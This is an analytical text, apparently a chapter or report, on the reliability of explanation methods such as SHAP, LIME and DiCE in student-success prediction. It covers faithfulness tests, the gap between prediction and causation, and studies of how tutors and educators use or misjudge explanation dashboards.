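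Rank correlation does not rise automatically in this way, so it is better evidence. For DiCE, the correlation between early and final rankings began around 0.55 and stayed slightly above 0.6 after that. For Gradient SHAP, it climbed from about 0.2 to 0.4 by the fifteenth score and stayed there. DiCE's eventual top five also emerged early, while the SHAP rankings did not settle until after the midterm. Both methods were therefore somewhat consistent over time, but DiCE was more consistent than Gradient SHAP.

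Rank agreement between SHAP and DiCE fell almost to zero by the end of the semester, but some of that fall would occur even between random rankings. Two random orderings match in one position on average, whatever their length, so their expected agreement drops from 1/5 to 1/42 as the rankings grow from 5 to 42 features. However, Kendall's correlation also fell, levelling off near 0.2, which means the methods put about 60% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance. The gap between SHAP and DiCE is therefore real, and more data didn't close it.

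Lu and colleagues also compared each student's ranking with the ranking for the whole test group. For DiCE, nearly every student's ranking matched the group's in about 2.5% of positions, or one in 42, which is again what chance would give. A class-wide ranking of assessments is therefore a poor guide to their order for one student.

Explanations from different years are also hard to compare, because an explanation can change even when the model hasn't. If the example class attempted 40% of the quizzes next year instead of 60%, the same model would give a student with the same record a quiz contribution of −0.4 instead of −1.2, because that record would be less unusual in the class.

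Tiukhova, Vemuri and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Learning Analytics*, designed a test that can separate these effects. They used two first-year courses at a Belgian university, with about 700 students per course in each of three years, and eight types of model. For each pair of successive years, they computed KernelSHAP rankings in four situations:

1. Last year's model explains last year's students.
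2. Last year's model explains this year's students.
3. The same model, retrained on this year's data, explains this year's students.
4. A model tuned from scratch on this year's data explains this year's students.

The model is identical in situations 1 and 2, so a change between them comes from the students, while a change between 2 and 3 comes from what the model learned. Tiukhova and colleagues compare the top 8 of 16 features, so the overlap must be well above 0.5, the level expected by chance, to indicate a stable explanation.

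They also checked how much the students' behaviour had changed. In the accountancy course, the distributions of 10 of the 16 features changed significantly in the second year, and 14 changed in the third, when the pandemic moved teaching online. With 700 students a year, a gap of about eight percentage points between two cumulative distributions is statistically significant, so some of these changes may be small. Even so, the 10 changes in an ordinary year suggest that a college should repeat the cohort test every year, not only after a crisis.

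### Removing the important features

If an explanation is faithful, the model should do worse without the features the explanation ranks highest. Padi and colleagues removed the top features, retrained the model without them and measured AUC on students who were not in the training data. They retrained because setting a feature to zero would create unrealistic records, which can cause errors. The table shows their results on the larger dataset, where the full model had an AUC of 0.777. Permutation importance is an older measure that shuffles one feature's values between records and checks how much the predictions worsen.

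| Features removed (of 13) | Top by TreeSHAP | Top by permutation importance | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.767 |
| 3 | 0.715 | 0.711 | 0.757 |
| 5 | 0.647 | 0.668 | 0.750 |
| 7 | 0.632 | 0.586 | 0.708 |
| 9 | 0.568 | 0.568 | 0.688 |

Removing the features TreeSHAP ranked highest hurt the model's performance far more than removing random ones. Removing the top features by permutation importance hurt it about as much, so the test supports sensible rankings in general rather than SHAP in particular. Comparing TreeSHAP only with random removal would not have shown this.

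The removal test also exposed mistakes in the data. In an earlier version of the study, AUC on the smaller dataset rose from 0.805 to 0.817 when the researchers removed a second top feature. The dataset contained duplicate rows, so a student's "previous" answers could include the one the model was supposed to predict. After the researchers removed the duplicates, recent accuracy dropped from the most important feature to the fifth, and they withdrew their advice about spaced review. The original explanation may well have been faithful to the faulty model, which did rely on recent accuracy.

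Retraining has its own weakness when features overlap. If quizzes and sessions always rise and fall together, a model retrained without quizzes uses sessions and predicts just as well. Quizzes would then appear not to matter, even if the original model relied on them and ignored sessions. Removing a feature and retraining tests whether the feature's information matters for prediction, and correlated clickstream features share much of their information.

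For one student, a quicker check is to replace a feature with the class average and rerun the original model. Replacing the example student's quizzes raises the predicted chance of passing from 45% to 73%. Replacing regularity instead raises it to 50%, and replacing videos lowers it to 40%. An explanation that used the whole class as its background and ranked videos first for this student would fail the check. The check requires no retraining, but the altered records may be unrealistic.

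### Data with a known answer

The most direct test is to explain a model whose workings are known. Cohausz did this with artificial students and found that LIME missed two features that mattered only in combination. A college could also fit a logistic regression to its own 420 weekly features, run the explanation method on it as if it were a black box, and compare the output with the explanation calculated from its weights.

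A faithfulness test has to compare each explanation with the quantity its method is meant to estimate. For a linear model, LIME without bins should return the model's weights, and SHAP should return each feature's contribution to the student's prediction. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) makes this point about earlier benchmarks, arguing that gradients, which are slopes, are the wrong reference for methods that divide a prediction among the features.

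Swamy and colleagues had no true explanation of their networks to compare against, so they used the course plan instead. The signal-processing instructor mapped which earlier weeks each week's skills depend on. The researchers then trained new models to predict whether a student would score above average on the assignment in week 5 or week 9, and explained them with LIME, PermutationSHAP and CEM. Week 5 builds on weeks 3 and 4, and all three methods gave high scores to some activity in week 4. The methods did less well on week 9, which builds on weeks 5 and 6. LIME missed the connection, PermutationSHAP gave somewhat higher scores to assignment work in week 6, and CEM identified only time spent on videos.

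The researchers call this partial success, which may overstate the result. Week 4 is a prerequisite for week 5, but it is also the week before, so a method that favoured recent activity would pass the week 5 check and fail the week 9 one, which is roughly what happened. A faithful explanation also has to describe what the model used, which may differ from what the course plan says students need to know. A network could predict week 9 scores well from week 8 activity, and an explanation that pointed to week 5 would then be wrong.

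### Whether disagreement is a fault

A common reply is that the methods should disagree because they answer different questions. Lu and colleagues explain their own results this way, since Gradient SHAP describes what contributed to the prediction and DiCE describes what would change it. The reply is correct, though incomplete. For the example student, the slopes, contributions and counterfactuals are all different and all correct.

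But that reply accounts for only some of the disagreement. KernelSHAP and PermutationSHAP estimate the same quantity, so a large gap between their results would be an error, as would a large gap between two runs of LIME on the same student. The reply also doesn't help an instructor who sees one list headed "reasons for this prediction" and doesn't know that another method would have produced a different one. The heading should at least state the question the list answers, for example "how this student differs from the class".

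Lu and colleagues propose keeping the features on which SHAP and DiCE agree. Across the test group, both methods ranked homework 1 to 4 and homework 6 as the most influential early assessments. All 14 homework assignments count equally towards the grade, so the grading scheme doesn't explain why the early ones stand out. For a single at-risk student, the instructor would act on the assessments that appear in both methods' results, or choose one method's results if the two have none in common.

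For the class as a whole, keeping only the features that appear in both lists is a sensible way to decide which assignments to look at first when revising a course, but it works less well for a single student. Two random top-five lists drawn from 42 assessments share at least one almost half the time, so one shared assessment is weak confirmation. Keeping only shared features can also remove the main reason a student was flagged. If the college sets DiCE not to change a past exam mark, that mark can never appear in both lists, even if it accounts for most of the prediction.

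Agreement between explanation methods also can't reveal a fault in the model itself. If duplicate rows have leaked the answers into the data, SHAP and DiCE may agree because both point to the leak. Lu and colleagues accept that agreement only raises confidence and is not evidence that an assessment causes anyone to pass. Developers can also produce agreement on purpose. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats it as a goal to train the model for. High agreement from such a model shows that the training worked, but it doesn't show that the explanations are faithful.

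### Explanations that hide something

The tests so far assume that nobody is trying to mislead. Padi and colleagues cite work by Slack and others showing that a developer can build a model that manipulates LIME and SHAP explanations. The model can rely on a feature the developer wants to hide, such as ethnicity, while the explanations point to harmless features. Agreement between LIME and SHAP doesn't rule this out, because both can be manipulated, and neither does stability, because a misleading explanation can also be stable.

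A college that buys a prediction system can't use the vendor's explanations as proof of what the model ignores. It needs the full list of inputs and permission to run the model on records it chooses. Staff can then change only the feature they suspect the model uses in real student records and count how many predictions change. Even if the model never receives that feature, they have to compare error rates between groups.

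## Telling what predicts failure from what causes it

A faithful explanation of a sound model can still lead to bad advice. If the example student had attempted 35% of the quizzes instead of 30%, the model would have predicted a 50% chance of passing instead of 45%. Whether the student's real chance would rise depends on why students who attempt more quizzes pass more often, and the training data don't show the reason.

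Suppose free time is the only reason that students who attempt most quizzes pass more often. In an invented class, half the students have enough time for the course, and 80% of them pass. The other half are short of time, and 30% of them pass. Of the students with enough time, 80% attempt most quizzes, but only 20% of the others do, and the quizzes teach nothing. Among students who attempt most quizzes, 70% pass, compared with 40% of those who attempt few. A model trained on this class would give quizzes a large weight, and SHAP would correctly show it. But if the college got everyone to attempt the quizzes, the pass rate would still be 55%.

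Real quizzes usually teach something, so part of such a gap may be a real effect. Clickstream data alone can't show how much.

A causal graph shows the difference. *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), a primer for physics education researchers, defines an arrow from X to Y to mean that changing X would change Y, but changing Y in some other way would not change X. In the invented class, arrows run from free time to both quizzes and passing, but no arrow runs from quizzes to passing. The model's data contain only quizzes and passing, which rise and fall together because both depend on free time.

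### Other reasons a feature can predict failure

Free time is a confounder here, a shared cause of the feature and the outcome. Smith (2023) gives another example in *Causal Discovery and Counterfactual Recommendations for Personalized Student Learning*. Motivated students attend more extra tutorials and also get better grades, so simply comparing attenders with non-attenders makes the tutorials look more effective than they are.

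A feature can also be a proxy for something nobody recorded. Students told Phiri and colleagues that motivation and prior computing experience mattered a great deal, but adding survey answers about them didn't improve the model. The survey answers may have been unreliable, or the early quiz scores may already have carried the same information. In the second case, "low quiz scores" in an explanation could mean that the student has never programmed before and needs an introduction to programming more than a reminder about quizzes.

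Reverse causation can make low activity predict dropout, because a student who has already decided to leave stops attempting quizzes. Advising that student to log in more often addresses a symptom of the decision. Da Silva and colleagues found that their dropout predictions worsened most when they removed the features describing activity and progress. They treat this as a check that the model works as intended and don't claim that it explains why students leave.

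Advising students to raise a measure can lead them to game it. Cavus and Kuzilek illustrate counterfactuals with an at-risk student who can pass by improving assessment results or by clicking more in the discussion forum. Forum clicks in their data range from 0 to 7,670, and a student could add a few hundred by reloading a page. The prediction would improve without the student learning anything. If enough students did this, forum clicks would stop predicting success for the next class.

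The opposite mistake is to overlook a feature that does cause success. Suppose attempting quizzes improves understanding, which improves the midterm score. A model that includes the midterm score may give quizzes almost no weight, because the score already reflects what students learned from them. The explanation would then leave out quizzes, even though attempting them would have helped the student. Weidlich, Gašević and Drachsler (2022), in *Causal Inference and Bias in Learning Analytics*, call this overcontrol bias.

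They also warn about collider bias, which can arise when a dataset includes only students selected by something that has several causes, such as staying in the course. Cavus and Kuzilek dropped students who withdrew or missed an assignment, which left 1,108 of 2,283. Good preparation and determination both help students stay, so the poorly prepared students who remain are likely to be unusually determined. Their determination could make poor preparation look less harmful than it is.

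### How the error reaches a dashboard

*Early Academic Capital as the Causal Origin of Dropout* (2026) repeats a long-standing criticism of the field, that rankings of important features don't identify where an intervention would work. Researchers still build systems that use the rankings to decide where to intervene.

Afzaal, Nouri and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Feedback and Intelligent Action Recommendations*, describe a dashboard for a distance programming course at Stockholm University as "explaining the root causes of the predictions". Read strictly, the phrase is about the model, since LIME does look for what produced a prediction. But the system then turns those causes into advice:

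1. A random forest predicts whether the student will score above 75% on the next assignment or quiz.
2. For a student predicted to score lower, LIME picks out the most influential features.
3. An algorithm adjusts the student's values until the prediction changes to "high achiever".
4. The dashboard lists the matching videos and exercises as recommendations, each with a priority.

The researchers write that students who follow the recommendations raise their probability of passing the exam. But the steps above show only that the model's predicted probability would rise.

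The evidence for a real effect comes from a class of 56 students, 34 of whom used the dashboard. Among those 34, the number of recommendations a student followed correlated very strongly with their exam score (0.86). But following a recommendation means doing more of the coursework, and students with more time or motivation would do more of it and score higher even without the dashboard.

The team also compared the first and second quiz scores of 20 users and 20 non-users. The users improved significantly, while the non-users' change just missed significance (p = 0.055). The team tested each group separately and did not compare the two. A direct comparison might well favour the users, but they had chosen to open the dashboard, so they may have differed from the non-users from the start.

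Afzaal and colleagues cite two papers by Kizilcec, Pérez-Sanagustín and Maldonado that illustrate the problem. The 2017 paper found that MOOC learners' strategies for managing their own study predict whether they reach their goals. The 2016 paper found that recommending such strategies did not improve performance. Perhaps the strategies don't cause success, or perhaps recommending them isn't enough to make people use them. A college would need different advice in the first case and a better way to deliver the same advice in the second.

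*Localized Actionable Explainability for MOOC Dropout Intervention Using Clickstream Learning Analytics* (Ouassil, Jebbeari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that bases each message directly on the feature with the largest SHAP contribution. If that feature is a low number of problem attempts, the message suggests one or two practice problems. If it is little movement through the course, the message suggests opening the next item. On a public MOOC dataset, the system produced messages for 13,237 flagged records, and about three-quarters of them received the same navigation message.

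Some of that repetition comes from how the team prepared the data. They had removed a feature for the variety of a learner's activity in week 2 because it correlated at 0.95 with the navigation feature. If they had kept variety and removed navigation, many of the same learners would presumably have been advised to combine videos with problems. Oddly, although the model used four weeks of data, 83% of the messages were prompted by something in week 2, and only 42 messages by something in week 4.

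Two of the learners had identical features, with one logged action each in week 1 and none in weeks 2 or 3. For both, the model predicted a 96% risk of dropping out and SHAP produced the same explanation, but only one dropped out. Ouassil and colleagues point to things the log doesn't contain, such as goals and offline study. They warn that the associations aren't causal and call the messages candidate suggestions, which they haven't tried on instructors or learners.

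### Why even a perfect prediction isn't enough

*On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (Liu, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) shows that knowing which students will fail is often of little use in deciding how to help them. In a simple version of the paper's model, a student returns for a second year only if their job leaves enough time to study and they have grasped calculus. The college can offer financial aid to address the lack of time or tutoring to address the trouble with calculus.

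Take 16 students, with each problem affecting one in four independently. Nine students have neither problem, three lack only time, three lack only calculus, and one lacks both. The college could choose whom to help in several ways:

| What the college knows | What it does | Students helped | Students who then return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly who will leave | Tutors all of them in calculus | 7 | 3 |
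| Who is overworked | Gives all of them financial aid | 4 | 3 |
| Who has time but lacks calculus | Tutors all of them in calculus | 3 | 3 |

A college that knew exactly who would pass or fail would need more than twice as many interventions as one that used a well-chosen diagnostic test. For yes-or-no problems like this one, Liu and colleagues prove that outcome prediction is the best guide to action only when a single decisive action exists. They also assume that the college already knows how time and calculus affect the outcome, which most colleges don't.

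Adding an explanation may not help much. If the model relies on midterm grades, the explanation could list "low midterm grade" first for all seven students who will leave, whatever their problems are.

Education experts interviewed for *Lost in Translation* (2022) raised a similar complaint. Rankings of feature importance did not fully meet their needs, and one senior lecturer thought that ranking fixed traits such as demographics could distract from behaviour that someone could change.

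### Limiting advice to changes a student can make

Someone who knows the course can start by sorting its features into three groups: fixed features, which can't change; changeable features, which can change only too slowly or with outside help; and actionable features, which can change in the time left.

| Feature | Kind | Who could respond | What it may stand for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Fixed | The college, through timetables or childcare | Family and job commitments |
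| Quizzes missed so far | Fixed | The instructor, by reopening them | Lack of time, or early difficulty |
| Hours of paid work | Changeable | The student, perhaps with financial aid | Money problems |
| Quizzes in the next two weeks | Actionable | The student | Time and motivation |
| Forum clicks | Actionable | The student | Interest, or confusion |

Sorting features takes little time and keeps those such as age out of the advice. But it doesn't check which features cause failure, and it can make the advice less useful by leaving mostly click counts, as in Cavus and Kuzilek's study. Smith requires a recommendation to be both causal and actionable.

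The remaining changes also have to fit into the weeks left. Suppose the example course has had ten quizzes, the student has attempted three, and two more open each week. Attempting one of next week's quizzes brings the share to 4 out of 12, or 33%, which is still below the 35% needed. Attempting both brings it to 42%. Reaching the class average of 60% would take four weeks without missing a quiz. (This assumes that the model's weights stay the same.)

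The activities behind these features also take up the same limited time. Raising quizzes from 30% to 35% adds 0.2 to the log-odds, but the gain disappears if the student makes time by cutting videos from 80% to 60%. Building a feasible counterfactual therefore requires the course schedule and an estimate of the student's available time. The clickstream doesn't record available time, so someone has to ask the student.

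### Writing down the causal assumptions

*When Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Cohausz, 2022) distinguishes explaining a model from using the model to interpret the world. In the paper's example, a model predicts that a student, Bob, will drop a course. He is also taking three other courses, and an explanation is likely to list all three as reasons for the prediction because each adds to his workload. But two of them teach material that helps with the course he is predicted to drop. A counterfactual might show that dropping one of these two would change the prediction, although the better advice would be to drop the third, which adds work and teaches nothing relevant. Neither workload nor competence is in the data, so only someone who knows the courses could work this out.

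Cohausz proposes the following procedure:

1. Use LIME or SHAP to find the features that matter for flagged students, and group students with similar explanations.
2. Look for research on general features such as age, and ask teaching staff about those specific to the course.
3. Draw a causal graph that includes causes nobody measured. Decide whether each link is direct, runs through something else or comes from a shared cause.
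4. Turn the graph into a regression, fit it to past students, and compare the results with the theory.
5. Combine the findings with feasible counterfactuals to design support.

On artificial data, this method recovered most of the true effects. But Cohausz built the regression knowing how the data had been generated, and acknowledges that the test therefore shows that the method works when its assumptions are right.

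In the paper's real example, the Mannheim computer science course, students who planned to take the exam on the later resit date were more likely to drop out. Cohausz suggests that they pay less attention during term and forget material in the two months before the resit, and recommends steering students towards the first date. But students who are already behind have a good reason to choose the resit. Being behind would then cause both the choice and the dropping out, and the regression could give the same result. Pushing those students into the earlier exam might make things worse.

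The graph makes the assumption easy to challenge, though it doesn't show which account is right. According to *LAK23 causal modelling*, people without technical training can read these graphs, and statisticians can translate them directly into models. Drawing one takes only pen and paper or a free tool called DAGitty. An instructor who knows why students choose the resit can add the missing arrow.

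Some researchers try to infer the graph from the data instead. Smith applied a causal discovery algorithm, which uses patterns of correlation to place the arrows, to data from 878 students in a first-year engineering mechanics course. The first graph had arrows from the final grade to earlier grades. After Smith ruled out arrows that went backwards in time, three causes remained: an earlier mechanics test, an earlier mathematics test and high-school mathematics.

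These are plausible, but a student at the end of the course can't change any of them. The algorithm also assumes that no important shared cause is missing from the data. The features Smith describes are mostly grades and background details, so they may well leave out motivation, the confounder in the tutorial example. On artificial data, a second run missed a real link, and the graphs became reliable only with much larger samples.

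### Estimating what a change would do

The most convincing way to find out whether quizzes help is to encourage a random half of the class to do more of them and compare the two halves' results. This requires enough students and encouragement that gets them to do more quizzes, and it gives an average effect that may not hold for every student.

Without an experiment, researchers can compare students who are alike on the confounders. The adjustment formula in *Causal Inference in Educational Systems* (2021), applied to the invented class, is

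P(pass | do(quizzes)) = Σ P(pass | quizzes, time) × P(time),

where the sum runs over students with and without enough time. The word "do" means that someone sets the number of quizzes instead of merely observing it. For students made to attempt most quizzes, the result is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 55%. For students made to attempt few, it is also 55%, so the 30-point gap disappears.

That only works if the college has measured free time accurately. Suppose it surveys students and one in five, at random, gives the wrong answer. Adjusting for the survey answers then shrinks the gap only from 30 points to 22, and an analyst could report a 22-point effect "after controlling for free time" when the true effect is zero.

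Adding more variables isn't a safe fix either. Adjusting for the midterm would hide whatever students had learned from the quizzes, and analyzing only students who finished the course could introduce collider bias. Analysts need to draw the causal graph first because it shows which variables to adjust for.

Another option is matching, which pairs each student who did many quizzes with a similar student who did few. It has the same weakness, since two students with the same grades and age can still have different amounts of free time. *Causal Inference in Higher Education* (2019), which applies matching to course choices, notes that results like these are hard to validate because nobody knows the true effects.

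Sometimes chance or a rule provides a better comparison. If a platform fault had closed the quizzes for one randomly assigned tutorial group, the college could compare that group with the others. If students below 50% on a placement test have to take extra quizzes, the college could compare those who scored 49% with those who scored 51%, since they are probably alike in most other ways. This comparison needs many students near the cut-off, and the result may not apply to students far from it.

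### What explanations offer without causes

Explanations that show only associations are still useful. Someone auditing a model can use them to see how it makes its predictions without knowing what causes students to fail. If an explanation shows that the model relies heavily on age, or on records from after the exam, the college can fix the model straight away.

Explanations of individual predictions can also produce reasonable advice. Cohausz describes a 2020 study in which Mu and colleagues looked at students who keep practising a skill without mastering it. The researchers turned the most important feature in each student's explanation into a recommendation, and the results generally matched what experts would have prescribed. This agreement is reassuring, but experts can also be wrong about causes, and Mu and colleagues noted that SHAP does not identify causes.

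The best use of an explanation may be to start a conversation. A tutor who sees that the example student has attempted three of ten quizzes can ask what got in the way. The student might mention a night job, trouble with algebra, or having already covered the material at school. Each answer calls for a different response, and in the last case it may be best to do nothing. The tutor's question works like the diagnostic test in Liu's example and takes little effort.

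Explaining a prediction only works if the tutor hasn't already decided that too few quizzes are the cause of the student's trouble. Telling a student with spare evenings to do more quizzes is probably harmless, even if the model is wrong about why they matter. But a student who works nights would have to give up sleep or paid hours to follow the same advice.

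## Giving explanations to instructors

An instructor can use an explained prediction to decide whom to contact, what to say to them, or how to redesign the course. Each use needs a different explanation.

An instructor deciding whom to contact needs a list showing each student's chance of passing and a one-line local explanation. The explanation helps the instructor spot wrong flags. Suppose the example student had handed in four quizzes on paper while the platform was down. An instructor who reads "flagged mainly for few quizzes attempted" can discard the flag, but a red dot alone wouldn't reveal the mistake. The list must also show which outcome the model predicts. The Open University gives tutors two predictions in one interface, one for passing the module and one for submitting the next assignment, and a student can be at risk on only one of them.

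Instructors could prioritize students with a marginal chance of passing over those most likely to fail. In an earlier Open University project, the student support team in Scotland contacted students in this marginal group. Under that rule, the example student, with a 45% chance of passing, would be contacted before a student with a 10% chance.

A tutor needs the student's record more than the attribution scores when deciding what to say. A record such as "attempted three of the ten quizzes so far" gives the tutor something to ask about, unlike a score such as "quizzes: −1.2". A counterfactual can add a target, such as attempting both of next week's quizzes, if someone has checked that the target fits the time left.

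An instructor who is redesigning a course needs a global explanation, broken down by week and activity. If most failing students stopped attempting quizzes in week 4, the instructor should look at that week, but one student's missed quizzes don't show that anything is wrong with the quizzes.

### How tutors used the Open University's predictions

In *Are We Living in LA (P)LA Land?*, Olney, Walker and colleagues (2021) interviewed 30 science and technology tutors who had access to the university's Early Alert Indicator dashboard in 2017–18. The dashboard showed each student's weekly clicks, their assignment marks, and a traffic light that turned red if the model predicted the student would not submit the next assignment.

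Twenty-five of the 30 tutors criticised the predictions, with comments such as "a bit too crude" and "completely wrong". Many complained both about students who were predicted to submit but didn't (which the paper calls "false positives") and about students who were predicted not to submit but did. Twelve tutors praised the data on students' clicks and marks, which they could interpret for themselves.

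Olney and colleagues suggest that tutors distrusted the predictions partly because they didn't understand where they came from. The Open University says its predictions come with justifications, but the three displays in the study don't appear to have included any. Tutors also considered the predictions unreliable before the first assignment and largely unnecessary after it, when they had a mark to judge by. Across ten modules, weekly visits to the dashboard fell from 765 in the first 11 weeks to 384 in the next block and 205 in the last.

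Twenty-one tutors used the dashboard to check something they already believed about a student, or as one put it, "to confirm a hunch". Seven said a red light had prompted them to act, or would if they had no information to contradict it. Only one could describe a particular student whose problem they had discovered this way. A prediction is most valuable when it concerns a student nobody is worried about, and tutors who look up only the students they are already worried about will miss it.

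In *Partnering with educators to take advantage of tools*, Herodotou describes Emma, an engineering student whose tutor could have missed that she was at risk. Emma appeared to be doing well but would have failed because of an upcoming pregnancy. The predictions led her tutor to notice a problem and step in. This is a single story from the person who led the dashboard's evaluation.

Six of the tutors in Olney's study said the data helped them structure difficult conversations, and one valued it as "additional evidence to kind of throw at students". Using it that way is risky because some of the modules relied mainly on printed books, and a student with few clicks may have been working steadily offline.

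The tutors had volunteered for the interviews. Olney and colleagues argue that volunteers probably favour the technology, so other tutors would have used it even less, but people with complaints also volunteer. Other evidence does point to limited interest. In one Open University project, 27 of the 92 tutors on a module volunteered to use risk data when deciding whom to contact. Five years after Olney's pilot, the university was still encouraging tutors to use the dashboard. *Vice-Chancellor endorses the EAI Dashboard* (2022), a news item from the university's Knowledge Media Institute (KMi), quotes a video message asking those who weren't using it to start.

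Many tutors preferred tools they could adapt. Twenty-six kept using other sources, and some went back to their own spreadsheets. *Explainability in Predictive Learning Dashboards*, a 2026 review of 22 empirical studies, examines four things in each dashboard, including user control.

### Relying too much or too little

Adding reasons to each red light might make tutors more willing to act on it, which helps when the prediction is right and does harm when it is wrong. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in *AI Knows Best?*, but on a different teaching task, which was judging whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective.

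Forty-seven trained tutors and 48 people recruited online judged some items alone and others with a verdict from GPT-4, a language model. The verdict came by itself, with written reasons, with highlighted words, or with both. The researchers chose the items so that GPT-4 was right on 16 of every 20. The table shows the tutors' results.

| | No AI | Verdict only | Verdict with written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
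| Tutor's errors where the AI was wrong | 52% | 66% | 75% |
| Tutor's errors where the AI was right | 25% | 21% | 16% |
| Overall accuracy | 70% | 70% | 73% |
| Seconds per item | 6.7 | 5.9 | 10.3 |

Across both groups, written reasons made people significantly more likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Highlighting had no significant effect on either kind of error. Neither format significantly improved accuracy, and GPT-4 alone would have scored 80%. The first column shows that tutors got about half of the AI's wrong items wrong even without its help, so the AI did not cause all of the 75%.

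Whether reasons help overall depends on how often the AI is right. Giving tutors reasons cut their errors by 5 points where the AI was right and added 9 points where it was wrong. If 80% of its verdicts are right, the net gain is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 9 = 2.2 points. If only half were right, as with the flags in the earlier example of 1,000 students, there would be a net loss of 2 points (0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 9 = −2). Reasons break even when the AI is right about 64% of the time. This calculation assumes that tutors would react to reasons for a flag as they did to reasons about praise, which may not be true.

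There are good reasons to doubt that assumption. The participants spent seconds on each item and knew nothing about the student, while Olney's tutors could compare a prediction with emails, phone calls and past assignments. The researchers also made sure that the AI was right on the first five items so that people wouldn't lose confidence in it, which can't be guaranteed in a live system. But the experiment may be a fair guide to how a new teaching assistant would behave. When shown only the AI's verdict, the people recruited online were wrong on 76% of the items that the AI got wrong, compared with 66% for the tutors.

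*Adjust for Trust* (2025), which is about general users, proposes giving supporting explanations when a person's trust is low. It cites earlier findings that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without checking them closely. Explanations might therefore help an instructor who dismisses every warning, while one who acts on every warning might benefit more from a list of last year's false alarms. Before opening the dashboard, both could list the students they would contact, then spend their time on those where their list and the dashboard differ.

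### Whether professors can spot a false explanation

Explanations help instructors catch wrong predictions only if instructors can tell good explanations from bad ones. *Trusting the Explainers* tested this in interviews with 26 university educators in technical subjects, most of them professors or lecturers. The first five were pilots, so the analysis covers the other 21.

Ten of the 21 considered a functional programming course that ran both as a flipped course and as a MOOC. The other eleven considered two MOOCs, one in numerical analysis and one in geomatics. For each course, the interview went as follows:

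1. The educator picked the two features most likely to indicate success and the two most likely to indicate failure.
2. The interviewer showed three charts of feature importance, labelled only M1, M2 and M3. One came from LIME and one from SHAP. The third was deliberately false. The researchers had taken the output of a contrastive method and switched features from signs of passing to signs of failing.
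3. The educator chose the explanation they agreed with most.

The interviewers presented all three as state-of-the-art methods and said that the models had a balanced accuracy of at least 90%. Converted from percentages to people, the choices were:

| Course | LIME | SHAP | Falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, flipped | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Programming, MOOC | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Numerical analysis | 0 | 6 | 5 |
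| Geomatics | 9 | 0 | 2 |

Educators chose the falsified explanation 40% of the time for the programming MOOC, where it was the most popular choice, and 45.5% of the time for numerical analysis. (The paper gives 19.2% for geomatics, but two out of eleven is 18.2%.) Across all four courses, they chose it 12 times out of 42. Random picking would have produced 14, so they were barely better than chance at avoiding it.

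Only three of the 21 educators chose the same method for both of their courses, which the researchers take as a sign of inconsistency. But the labels changed between courses, so nobody could have followed a method on purpose, and the totals in the table imply about four matches by chance. The educators also agreed strongly with one another on two courses, choosing SHAP for the flipped programming course and LIME for geomatics. They seem to have had similar ideas of what a plausible chart looks like, but a different method produced that chart in each course.

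The researchers have only weak evidence for their suggestion that people trusted whichever explanation confirmed their beliefs. The features that educators picked beforehand matched their preferred explanation in only about 26% of cases, and this figure means little without the same figure for the explanations they rejected.

The format of the charts may have contributed. The educators found it hard to accept that a chart could show that video time mattered but not whether more of it was better. Someone who looks mainly for the longest bars can easily miss a reversed direction. A sentence such as "students who attempted fewer quizzes got lower predictions" states the direction explicitly, so an instructor can question it.

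### Ideas for redesigning the course

In the last part of each interview, the educators saw which features had changed most in importance between their two courses, and roughly when in the course those features mattered. Eighteen of the 21 suggested at least one improvement to the course design. In the programming group, seven of ten suggested changing the curriculum, for instance by reordering the material. In the other group, five of eleven suggested redistributing the problems over the course and four suggested shorter videos.

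The researchers conclude that explanations are useful for course design. But the people who drew ideas from the charts had just picked false charts almost as often as chance would predict, so their ideas are no evidence that the charts are right. Many of the ideas, such as shorter videos or deadline reminders, are also standard advice that an experienced teacher could give without data.

Some educators seem to have come up with an explanation to fit the chart. They commonly argued that students took longer to answer quiz questions correctly towards the end because the quizzes went straight to complex problems. But they had seen only that time per correct answer was an important sign of failure late in the course, and a feature can become more important without its values rising. The interviewers also told them that the numerical analysis course had few quizzes, although the paper's course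 data list more than twice as many quizzes per video for it as for geomatics.

Instructors can get good ideas from a wrong chart. For example, a professor might look at the late quizzes, find that they start with the hardest question, and add a warm-up. That would probably improve the course, but a simple graph of quiz results might have led to the same discovery. To find out what explanations add, researchers could give one group of instructors a real explanation, another a falsified one, and a third only basic course statistics. Other teachers could then judge the ideas without knowing which group produced them. The interviews made no such comparison, so the 85.71% is mostly evidence that educators are willing to interpret what they see.

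### What teachers' ratings measure

Asking teachers which explanation they like is easier than testing whether it helps them. Swamy and colleagues surveyed teachers about InterpretCC, the neural network that selects a few features or groups of features for each student. They recruited 56 teachers online and excluded five who failed the practice questions. The other 51 saw explanations for four students on a signal-processing MOOC, three of whom had failed the course, and rated each explanation from 1 to 5. The table compares InterpretCC's two designs with two other interpretable networks, a NAM and a SENN.

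| Criterion | NAM | SENN | Group routing | Feature gating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 3.25 | 3.30 | 3.53 | 3.88 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.28 | 3.64 | 3.36 | 3.78 |
| Actionability | 3.08 | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.77 |
| Completeness | 3.18 | 3.76 | 3.10 | 3.67 |
| Conciseness | 3.13 | 2.82 | 3.72 | 3.68 |
| Weighted overall score | 3.20 | 3.38 | 3.41 | 3.78 |

Feature gating had the highest overall score and scored significantly higher than the other two models on every measure except completeness. Group routing scored nearly the same as SENN overall but lower on trustworthiness.

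Swamy and colleagues warn that the presentation may have influenced these ratings, because they had to process the NAM and SENN explanations heavily to make them readable. The displays also differed in content. Teachers saw a short list of features and a graph of the student's behaviour over four weeks for feature gating, but importance scores for 15 of the 180 weekly inputs for the NAM. They may simply have preferred seeing what the student did, and a designer could add such a graph to any of these models.

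The teachers never learned how accurate the models were or whether the four students had passed, so their trustworthiness ratings can't show whether an explanation helps people recognise a wrong prediction. A high actionability rating doesn't show that a teacher would give good advice either. A better test would be to ask teachers to write the message they would send, then have someone who knows the student check it.

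### A note about the example student

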